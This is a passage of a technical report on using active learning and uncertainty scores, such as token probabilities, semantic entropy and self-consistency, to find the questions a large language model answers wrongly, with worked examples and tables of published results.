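# Active learning methods for finding the questions a large language model gets wrong

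## What a knowledge boundary is, and why active learning might find it

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples it learns from, instead of taking whatever comes. It suits problems where examples are plentiful but their correct answers take a lot of work to get. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself.

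Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, create a similar shortage once they are in use. A model can easily answer a hundred thousand questions, but finding out whether an answer is right can take an expert, a long search or an experiment. Wrong answers are worth finding mainly because developers can use them to teach the model to abstain, that is, to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, and to train whatever oversees the model, whether a second model that scores its outputs or a human reviewer. Nobody can check every answer, and active learning offers methods for choosing which ones to check.

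The *target model* is the language model being searched for errors. The *pool* is the set of unchecked questions the method can choose from. A *label* here is a trusted verdict on whether the target model's answer to a question is right, whereas in most of machine learning it is the correct category for an example. The *budget* is the number of labels, or of calls to the model, that the search can use. The *acquisition score* is the number a method uses to rank questions for labelling.

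Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, boils the usual procedure down to a few lines. Pick a few items from the pool at random and get their labels. Fit a model to the labels seen so far. Score everything left in the pool, buy a label for the top scorer, then go back to the fitting step and repeat until the budget runs out. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) writes the choice at round $t$ as

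$$x_t^* = \arg\max_{x \in U_t} A(x; \theta_{t-1})$$

where $U_t$ is the pool at that round, $A$ is the acquisition score and $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the model's parameters as the previous round left them. Methods differ mainly in $A$. In uncertainty sampling, for instance, $A$ is highest for the item the model is least sure about.

When active learning is applied to a language model, the loop can refit either the target model or a small, separate model that predicts the target model's errors. In the second case, the target model does not change.

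### One loop, three goals

The classic goal of active learning is to improve a model. Settles gives a toy example in which a classifier must tell apart two overlapping clouds totaling 400 points. With 30 labels, the classifier reached 70% accuracy when the points to label were chosen at random and 90% when they were chosen by uncertainty. On a real task, sorting messages about baseball from messages about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with uncertainty selection.

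The same loop can also measure a model. In *active testing*, the searcher picks questions so that a few labels give a close estimate of the model's error rate. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to large models in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*.

The searcher may instead want the errors themselves. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) calls this task active search, where the aim is to find members of one class as quickly as possible, as in fraud detection or drug discovery. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) scores a search by counting the wanted items among those labelled. For a language model, the wanted items are wrong answers, and *ProbeLLM* (2026) is a system built to find them automatically. Such a search can be measured by its *yield*, the share of labelled questions the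 model gets wrong, and its *recall*, the share of all the errors in the pool that the search has found.

Improving a predictor of the model's errors and collecting those errors call for labeling different questions. Suppose the predictor estimates the probability that the model will get each question wrong. Labeling questions near 50% is a sensible way to improve the predictor, because it has the most to learn from them. To collect errors, it is sensible to label the questions with the highest probabilities, a rule that *Similarity Search* calls "most-likely positive".

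*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) proves that, when the wanted items are common enough, any method that can learn a good classifier can also find one of them, by running the learner until it gets its first positive label. The converse is false, because in some problems finding an item takes only one label, while the number needed to learn a classifier grows with the problem's complexity. The guarantee also covers finding only one item, not most of the errors in a pool. A good record at training classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a method will find a model's mistakes.

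### What counts as knowing

A model's knowledge boundary is the limit of what it can be relied on to answer, and researchers draw it in several places. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a single piece of knowledge $k$, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. $Q_k$ is the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express this fact. A tester can try only a subset, $\hat{Q}_k$. The survey uses these sets, the probability $P_\theta(a \mid q)$ that the model gives to the right answer $a$ when asked $q$, and a threshold $\epsilon$ to define four types of knowledge.

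| Type of knowledge | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for every pair in $\hat{Q}_k$ | Right under every wording the tester tries |
| Prompt-sensitive known | $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for some pair in $Q_k$, but below $\epsilon$ for some pair in $\hat{Q}_k$ | Right under some wording, wrong under one the tester tried |
| Model-specific unknown | $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for every pair in $Q_k$ | Wrong under every wording, though people know the answer |
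| Model-agnostic unknown | $Q_k$ is empty | Nobody knows the answer |

Three nested boundaries separate the rows. The *outward* boundary encloses only prompt-agnostic knowledge. The *parametric* boundary also includes prompt-sensitive knowledge, since that too is stored in the model's parameters. The *universal* boundary encloses everything people know and can express as a question. Only the outward boundary can be observed directly. To show that a fact lies beyond the parametric boundary, a tester would have to try every possible wording, because any untried one might work.

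Researchers often set the boundary by sampling a model's answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for models that answer questions about images in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*. They drew 30 answers to each question, had another model grade each answer from 1 to 5, and averaged the grades. For a "hard" boundary, they counted a question as inside if its average reached a chosen threshold. For a "soft" boundary, they kept the average itself. They admit that the boundary is "a rather vague concept".

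*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) describes a frontier between stable, correct answers and guessing, which shifts with the task, the domain and the prompt. This report uses "knowledge boundary" in a similar sense, to mean the line between questions the target model reliably answers correctly and those it does not. The boundary depends on how questions are worded, so two questions about the same fact can fall on opposite sides.

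A model can get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, or despite knowing it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, where "hallucination" means a factually incorrect output. They had three small open models answer general-knowledge questions six times each, once by choosing the most likely word at each step and five times with some randomness. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right all six times and as not knowing it if it was never right, and they set aside the cases in between. Then they asked the "known" questions again inside a different prompt. Between 4% and 24% of the answers became wrong, with the highest rates when the prompt already contained false answers to other questions. Milder prompts also caused errors. When told to be truthful and accurate, Llama-3.1-8B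 changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

Errors a model makes despite knowing the answer need a different remedy from errors caused by ignorance. When Simhi and colleagues added a sentence asking for factual answers, it corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but never more than 3.2% of the errors from ignorance. To avoid those, the model has to use an outside source or abstain.

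Their six-answer test, however, counts an answer the model never gives as one it lacks, even though the model may have stored it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage separately by showing models the stretch of a Wikipedia page leading up to a fact and checking whether they could supply it. By the paper's definition, a model *encodes* a fact if, on at least one of two such tasks, more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight, are right. It *knows* the fact if it passes the same mark on all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction (where did Oasis first play, and who first played at the Boardwalk?).

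Leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Yet they failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

So for strong models, at least on the kind of fact found in Wikipedia, most errors involve facts the model has encoded but fails to recall. A label records only that an answer is wrong, so telling ignorance from failed recall takes more questions about the same fact, which uses more of the budget. Recall failures are more common for facts from less-visited pages. Among facts it had encoded, Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Because failures cluster in this way, an active learning method might be able to find them.

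### Being unsure and being wrong

Labels cost money, so the acquisition score has to come from something cheaper. The obvious candidate is the target model's own uncertainty. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* gives the usual reasoning, which is that high uncertainty indicates the model is unlikely to answer correctly, so the question probably lies outside one of its boundaries.

Uncertainty, however, marks a model's *decision boundary*, which differs from its knowledge boundary. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points at which it rates two categories as equally likely. For a language model, the counterpart is the set of questions on which its probability spreads over rival answers. If a model puts 97% of its probability on the wrong date for a battle, the question is far from the decision boundary but well outside the knowledge boundary. On another question, the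 model may split its probability between two dates and happen to give the right one.

Dasgupta gives an example in which active learning can make such a mistake permanent. The data fall into four groups along a line, with 45% of the points in each outer group and 5% in each inner one. A first random sample will probably come from the outer groups alone. The learner then puts its dividing point in one of the inner groups and keeps querying items near it. It never queries the other inner group, about which it is "mistakenly confident". However many labels it gets, it stays wrong on 5% of the data, while the best dividing point would be wrong on 2.5%. Settles notes that a learner that concentrates on its decision boundary is "assuming" it can adequately explain the rest of the data.

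Language models show the same gap between confidence and correctness. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied models' errors on questions the models had answered correctly six times out of six under a plain prompt. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word-piece, how far that probability exceeded the runner-up's, and *semantic entropy*, the spread of sampled answers over distinct meanings. They set each cut-off for certainty where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Even so, 9–43% of the errors counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure, and many right answers counted as uncertain.

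These models had at most 27 billion parameters, and the figures exclude errors from ignorance, so they do not show what share of all errors are confident. They do show that the share can be far from negligible. Ordinary accuracy scores do not separate a confident wrong answer from one given with suitable doubt, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, so more knowledge would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data, for example when a question is ambiguous and has several valid answers. Either kind can make a model answer the same question differently on different tries, but only epistemic uncertainty indicates ignorance, so it would help to tell them apart.

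Papers differ on whether this spread is aleatoric or epistemic. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* groups variation among outputs with the data-side measures, which makes it aleatoric. *HACK* reports the common intuition that a model gives low-certainty answers when it lacks knowledge, which makes spread a sign of epistemic uncertainty, but it also lists ambiguity among the causes. Both readings are probably right for some questions, so it is safer to describe only the behaviour. An answer is *stable* if its meaning stays the same across repeated samples from the model, and *unstable* otherwise.

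### A pool of 1,000 questions

An invented example shows what a search by uncertainty can gain and what it can miss. Suppose a target model has answered 1,000 questions, 200 of them wrongly, and that the answers divide like this:

| | Unstable | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

One answer in five is wrong, so a searcher who labels 200 questions at random will find about 40 errors. A searcher who first samples the model several times on each question can instead choose the 200 from the 220 unstable questions. Of those 220, 120 have wrong answers, so this search finds about 109 errors. The yield rises from 20% to 55%. Recall rises by the same amount, but only because the number of labels happens to equal the total number of errors.

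That is a large gain for some extra sampling. Labeling the 100 unstable answers that turn out to be right is also somewhat useful, because the model does not give them reliably, so they too lie outside the knowledge boundary. The other 80 errors are stable, and are known as self-consistent errors. They are among 780 stable answers, and stability doesn't help decide which of those to check first. A search that checks only unstable answers can therefore find at most 120 of the 200 errors.

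The argument for searching by uncertainty and then using the results depends on four premises. Each is an empirical claim about models and labels, and experiments will test them in turn.

1. Errors score higher than right answers.
2. Few errors score low.
3. The labels are right.
4. The chosen questions can stand for the rest.

Premise 1 can easily hold without premise 2, although the two sound similar. The usual measure for premise 1 is the AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the invented pool it is about 0.74, so premise 1 holds, but premise 2 fails because 40% of the errors have the lowest possible uncertainty score.

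Premise 3 is easy to assume without checking. Berrada and colleagues traced their method's failure on a sentiment classification dataset to its many incorrect labels. The damage also varies across the pool. If the checker wrongly rejects one right answer in twenty, it adds 5 false errors to the 120 real ones in the unstable part of the pool, and 35 to the 80 real ones in the stable part.

Premise 4 matters when someone uses the labels to draw conclusions about unchecked questions. In the example, 55% of the labelled answers are wrong, compared with 20% in the whole pool. A detector trained on those 200 questions would also have no examples of stable errors to learn from.

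## Uncertainty sampling with a single model's confidence

The simplest acquisition score is a single model's uncertainty about its own answer. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called this approach uncertainty sampling. They trained classifiers to pick out news headlines on rare subjects, such as Burma or savings bonds, from a pool of 319,463. For each subject, they started with three headlines that belonged. The classifier then estimated the probability that each other headline belonged, and they looked up labels for the four with probabilities nearest 0.5, two above and two below. They then refitted the classifier, and went through this cycle 249 times.

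In most cases, random selection needed at least 100,000 labels to match the classifier that uncertainty sampling produced with 999 or fewer. Lewis and Gale also tried labelling the headlines with the highest probabilities, but this produced worse classifiers. For the Burma category, this method scored 0.20, compared with 0.65 for uncertainty sampling, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed and wrongly included headlines lower the score.

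Lewis and Gale compared their method to training a classifier on the examples it gets wrong. Those examples are unknown before labelling, so the method predicts them from the classifier's own uncertainty. A search for a language model's errors relies on the same kind of prediction. Lewis and Gale acknowledged that a single classifier underestimates its true uncertainty and may poorly represent all the classifiers that would fit the labels.

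### Least confidence, margin and entropy

With two categories, the least certain item is simply the one nearest 0.5. With more, there are three common ways to score uncertainty. If $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ are the most probable and second most probable answers to question $x$, the scores are

$$A_{\text{least confidence}}(x) = 1 - P_\theta(\hat{y}_1 \mid x)$$

$$A_{\text{margin}}(x) = -\left[P_\theta(\hat{y}_1 \mid x) - P_\theta(\hat{y}_2 \mid x)\right]$$

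$$A_{\text{entropy}}(x) = -\sum_i P_\theta(y_i \mid x) \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Least confidence looks only at the top answer, margin at the gap between the top two, and entropy at the whole distribution. With two categories they all rank items in the same order, but with more they can disagree. Here are two invented questions, one with three possible answers and one with five:

| Probabilities of the answers | Least confidence | Gap between top two | Entropy (natural log) |
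|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.44 |

Margin sampling picks the three-answer question, because its top two answers are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy pick the five-answer question.

Least confidence has the best justification for finding errors. If the probabilities are accurate, it equals the chance that the model's top answer is wrong, which is 50% for the three-answer question and 55% for the five-answer one. Margin is better suited to teaching a classifier to tell two similar categories apart. Entropy rises when the remaining probability is spread over more answers, even if the top answer is just as likely to be right.

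### Scores for free-text answers

A chatbot doesn't choose from a short list of categories. It writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the *sequence likelihood* of an answer $\hat{y}$ with $L$ tokens:

$$P_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P_\theta(\hat{y}_i \mid \hat{y}_{<i}, x)$$

where $\hat{y}_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$th. A low likelihood counts as high uncertainty, much as in least confidence.

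Unfortunately, the likelihood also depends on length, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Each factor is below 1, so every extra token lowers the product. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and a twenty-token answer gets 0.12. Phrasing matters too. A model may have no doubt that the capital of France is Paris and still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". (Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing.)

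The usual correction for length is to average over the tokens, as *perplexity* does. But most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict, and *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining all of them can dilute the signal from the few that determine whether the answer is correct. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, a name the answer depends on, with 0.30. The average (a geometric mean) is 0.88, so the answer still scores as confident. Some methods therefore give more weight to the tokens that matter most. For example, Claim-Conditioned Probability, described in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024), splits the answer into separate claims and scores each from its own tokens.

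The searcher can also ask the model how confident it is. For *P(True)*, the searcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". For *stated confidence*, the model writes a number alongside its answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model asked for a single number can focus on its top answer. To bring in other answers, the searcher can instead ask the model to list two candidates with a probability for each, or to divide a total of 1 among several candidates, including "None of the above". Stated confidence needs only the model's text, so it works even when a company hides the token probabilities.

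A *probe* instead uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing text. The searcher trains a small classifier to predict from these whether the model's answer is right. Training requires labelled examples, which use up some of the budget before the search begins.

### Scoring a question before the model answers it

Long answers take time to generate, and a pool may hold many thousands of questions. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, introduced a score, *Internal Confidence*, that can be computed without generating an answer or training the model. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and tell it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They then compute how its probability divides between the two words, without having it write the reply.

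Normally that probability comes from the model's last layer at the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues also compute it from earlier layers and tokens, then take a weighted average:

$$\text{IC} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_n^{(l)} \, P(\text{Yes} \mid h_n^{(l)})$$

Here $h_n^{(l)}$ is the hidden state for token $n$ at layer $l$, $L$ is now the number of layers, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. The weights shrink in proportion to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the last layer or the last token, so nearly all the weight is on the last two layers and the last two tokens.

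The method uses a weighted average across layers and tokens because the last position isn't always the most informative. In Llama-8B, for example, an earlier layer and token best separated the maths problems the model could solve from those it couldn't. The average is a compromise that works without labelled questions, which would be needed to find the best position for each model and task.

On maths problems with Qwen-14B, the method took 0.3 seconds per question, compared with 10 to 181 seconds for eight scores that need the model to answer first. A searcher could score a whole pool this way and have the target model answer only the questions chosen for labelling. But the method needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

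### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Calibration helps someone decide whether to trust an answer, but choosing questions to label only requires ranking them well by how likely the model is to be wrong. If 80% of the answers in a pool are right, a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to rank the questions. A model that always assigns between 95% and 99% is badly overconfident, but its errors are still easy to find if they cluster near 95%.

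Chen and colleagues found that Qwen-14B's Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 on general-knowledge questions, but as an estimate of accuracy, it was off by an average of 26.5 percentage points. A plain average over layers and tokens was off by only 3.5 points but had a lower AUROC of 0.67. Internal Confidence is the better score for choosing questions because its AUROC is higher.

Calibration can still affect a ranking if it differs between subjects. If a model is overconfident about law but not about chemistry, a list that mixes questions from both will put its legal errors too far down. Calibration also matters when choosing a cut-off, such as a confidence level below which the model should abstain.

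### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Premise 1, that errors score higher than right answers, holds in most of these experiments, but often only modestly. Chen and colleagues compared several scores for Qwen-14B on TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and GSM8K (school maths problems). These are the AUROCs for the single-model scores:

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
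| Sequence likelihood | 0.769 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Perplexity | 0.751 | 0.715 | 0.655 |
| P(True) | 0.652 | 0.604 | 0.652 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

Chen and colleagues describe Internal Confidence as the best on GSM8K, but their own figures put sequence likelihood ahead. Its real advantage is speed.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions with 200 errors, if the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, labelling the 200 most uncertain questions would find about 57 errors with an AUROC of 0.60, 78 with 0.70 and 94 with 0.77. Random selection would find 40. The shape of the score distributions also matters. In the original version of that pool, labelling the 200 most uncertain questions found 109 errors with an AUROC of 0.74, because the unstable answers formed a compact group with a high error rate.

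Results are worse for harder questions and smaller models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Internal Confidence had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.61 for three models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. P(True) was no better than guessing on two of the three benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.48.

Premise 1 can fail outright, as it did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. When Chen and colleagues used only the last layer and token to judge whether a model could answer these questions, the AUROCs were between 0.40 and 0.43. The models tended to be *more* confident about the questions they got wrong, so a search by uncertainty would have done worse than random selection. Internal Confidence raised the AUROCs to between 0.56 and 0.63, but it needed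 100 labelled questions to choose which layer and token to centre it on.

Some published AUROCs are also too high because of how researchers grade the answers. Santilli and colleagues compared seven grading methods across four models, four datasets and eight uncertainty scores. A popular method, ROUGE-L, counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and its usual version favours short answers, as does sequence likelihood. A shared bias like this makes the score appear to predict correctness better than it does. Under such graders, an answer's length in words or characters looked like a competitive measure of uncertainty, but it came last when another language model did the grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with people in a check of 450 answers.

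This probably affects the table above, where the likelihood figures for TriviaQA and SciQ may be inflated because Chen and colleagues graded those answers with ROUGE-L. They used a language model to grade GSM8K, where sequence likelihood had its lowest AUROC of the three datasets.

All these experiments used fairly small open models, so they leave open how well the scores work on the strongest models of 2026.

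### Small changes to the prompt

An AUROC measures how well a score performs on average, with one wording of each question. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six such methods keep picking out the same questions when the prompt changes slightly. The tests used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). Each method classified some questions as unknown to the model. Zhao and colleagues then ran each method again after adding spaces, introducing typos, shuffling the answer options or putting a simple worked example in the prompt.

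To measure agreement, they divided the number of questions flagged both times by the number flagged at least once. For four of the methods, applied to Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the results were:

| Method | Extra spaces | Typos | Shuffled options | One worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49% | 46% | 44% | 68% |
| Stated confidence | 42% | 42% | 20% | 27% |
| Probe on hidden states | 40% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
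| Asking whether the answer is right | 66% | 62% | 52% | 49% |

So adding extra spaces, which doesn't change the meaning, replaced many of the flagged questions with different ones. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. One of the remaining methods adds "none of the above" to the options and flags a question if the model chooses it. Its consistency was highest with the 3-billion-parameter model and lower with the 70-billion-parameter one.

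The methods also disagreed. For Mistral-7B, stated confidence and the "none of the above" method made the same decision on 54% of MMLU questions but only 7% of HellaSwag questions. On HellaSwag, then, one method flagged almost everything the other let through.

Part of this instability comes from confidence thresholds. Several of the methods choose a threshold using a separate set of questions, and some thresholds came out as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01, so the method flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. Zhao and colleagues replaced the extreme thresholds with 0.5 and retested stated confidence on HellaSwag with shuffled options. On a measure that also counts the questions a method doesn't flag, its consistency rose from 0.05 to 0.48, which is still low. A searcher who labels questions from the top of a ranking doesn't need a threshold and so avoids this part of the problem.

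The model's answers can also change. Adding a worked example to the prompt barely changed which questions token probability flagged for Mistral-7B, but the model gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions left unflagged both times. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's knowledge gaps should stay the same under such small changes. That is reasonable if "knowledge" means what the model has stored, but if it means what the model can reliably answer, some of the gaps really do change with the prompt.

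Overall performance changed much less than the choice of questions did, which is more reassuring for someone searching for errors. When Mistral-7B was asked whether its answer was right, a combined measure of yield and recall stayed at 0.50 after spaces, typos and shuffling, even though many of the flagged questions were different. Two people using slightly different prompts might therefore find different errors but a similar number of them. Averaging each question's score over several wordings should make the choice less arbitrary, but it would require more calls to the model, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

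### Questions that stay uncertain

Uncertainty sampling also tends to select ambiguous questions, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things, because they can get high uncertainty scores. The same is true of clear questions that the model can't learn to answer from a few more examples.

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can hurt when the goal is to train a model. The study tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about images, using five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse.

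To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on an entire pool and tracked the probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the questions in VQA-2, one of the datasets, that probability stayed low throughout. They examined 100 such questions from VQA-2 and another dataset, and all belonged to recognizable groups, which they call *collective outliers*. Some required reading text in the image, some required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and some were too vague to have one answer. The active learning methods chose these questions early and in large numbers, and moved on to easier ones only as the outliers ran out.

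When the researchers removed half the pool, mostly outliers, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection to perform equally well. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. This is strong evidence that the outliers had made active learning less effective, but removing them isn't a practical fix, because identifying them required the correct answer to every question in the pool.

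More recent work with language models also found little benefit from simply choosing the most uncertain examples. In *Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions*, Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) chose 20 examples to label and used them as demonstrations in a model's prompts. When they measured uncertainty from token probabilities, average accuracy across six datasets and seven small models was 54.2% with the most uncertain examples and 54.8% with random ones. When they measured it from disagreement among five sampled answers, accuracy was 59.2% with the most uncertain examples and 58.8% with random ones.

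Those experiments tried to improve a model, and outliers are less of a problem when the aim is to find its errors. If a model can't read text in images, its wrong answers to questions that require this are real errors, and it should learn to decline such questions. The risk is using most of the budget on hundreds of examples of the same weakness. Vague questions are worse, because the searcher learns little about what the model knows when only one of several reasonable answers is labeled correct. Chen and colleagues assumed that their datasets contained few ambiguous questions, so their AUROCs may overestimate performance on questions from real users.

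Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a separate classifier to recognize questions outside the model's range and using its predictions to adjust the uncertainty scores. The classifier would need some examples of such questions. They also suggest updating a record of what the model has learned after each round of labelling, and using it to steer later rounds away from questions that look unlearnable. This second idea would need care in a search for errors, because it could steer the search away from the questions on which the model ought to abstain.

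Another remedy is to spread the labels out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested Cover-ICL, which links similar examples and chooses ones that are close to as many uncertain examples as possible, while avoiding choices that cover the same neighbours. When uncertainty was estimated from token probabilities, the method beat random selection by 1.5 percentage points on average, but when it was estimated from sampled answers, the method did 0.5 points worse. They attribute the difference to sampled answers being a cruder measure of uncertainty, which makes it harder to tell which groups of similar examples to cover.

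## Repeated sampling and self-consistency as signs of error

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. A searcher can ask each question several times and check whether the answers agree. Unlike most of the scores in the previous section, this check requires only the text of the answers.

Wang and colleagues had a different use in mind when they introduced *self-consistency* in 2022. They sampled several chains of reasoning from a model and returned the most common final answer, which made the model more accurate. As *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) explains, they assumed that a hard problem has several routes to its one right answer, while errors diverge. If so, agreement is also a sign that an answer is right. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning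 Models*, write the score for $K$ samples as

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$th answer and $\hat{a}$ is the most common one. It is simply the share of samples that give the most common answer. A searcher would label the questions with the lowest scores first.

### From ten answers to one score

Counting matching answers is easy when they are numbers or option letters. With free text, the searcher has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this with semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed further. It takes three steps:

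1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

In the simplest version, the probability of a meaning $c$ is the share of the samples in its group, and

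$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Another version weights each answer by its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well, so the unweighted one can be used on models whose probabilities are hidden.

Suppose a searcher asks a model ten times where Oasis played its first gig. The model answers the Boardwalk seven times, a second club twice and a third club once. The entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or about 0.80 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The self-consistency score is 0.7. If the other three answers had each been a different club, the score would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94 nats.

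The entropy would be zero if all ten answers named the same club, whether that was the Boardwalk or a wrong one.

The grouping step sometimes makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their grouping was right for 92.7% on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model said a television service launched "in 1998" in some samples and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

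Long answers are harder to sort into groups because two of them may agree only in part. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, skip the grouping and average the similarity $s$ between every pair of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they name the same club and 0 when they don't, the 7, 2 and 1 split scores 0.46. Ten identical answers score zero on this measure too.

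### Where the signal is strong

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping the answers.

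In the same study, a probe trained on labelled answers averaged 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy used no labels, which is an advantage at the start of a search, when the searcher has none and doesn't know what kinds of questions the model gets wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. They exclude consistent errors, such as those a model makes because its training data contained a common misconception. But they compute their AUROCs over errors of every kind. Since semantic entropy still beat methods that can in principle detect consistent errors, they infer that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error.

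That is reasonable for the models they tested, but it doesn't show that few errors are stable. In the earlier pool of 1,000 questions, the AUROC was 0.74 even though 40% of the errors were stable.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, provide the most direct test of premise 2, that few errors score low. They collected models' most likely answers to questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, and had a language model grade them. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likelier words. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the original answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

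For each of four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral), they then built two test sets per dataset. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with equal numbers of errors and of right answers. These are the ranges of AUROCs across models and datasets:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
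| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
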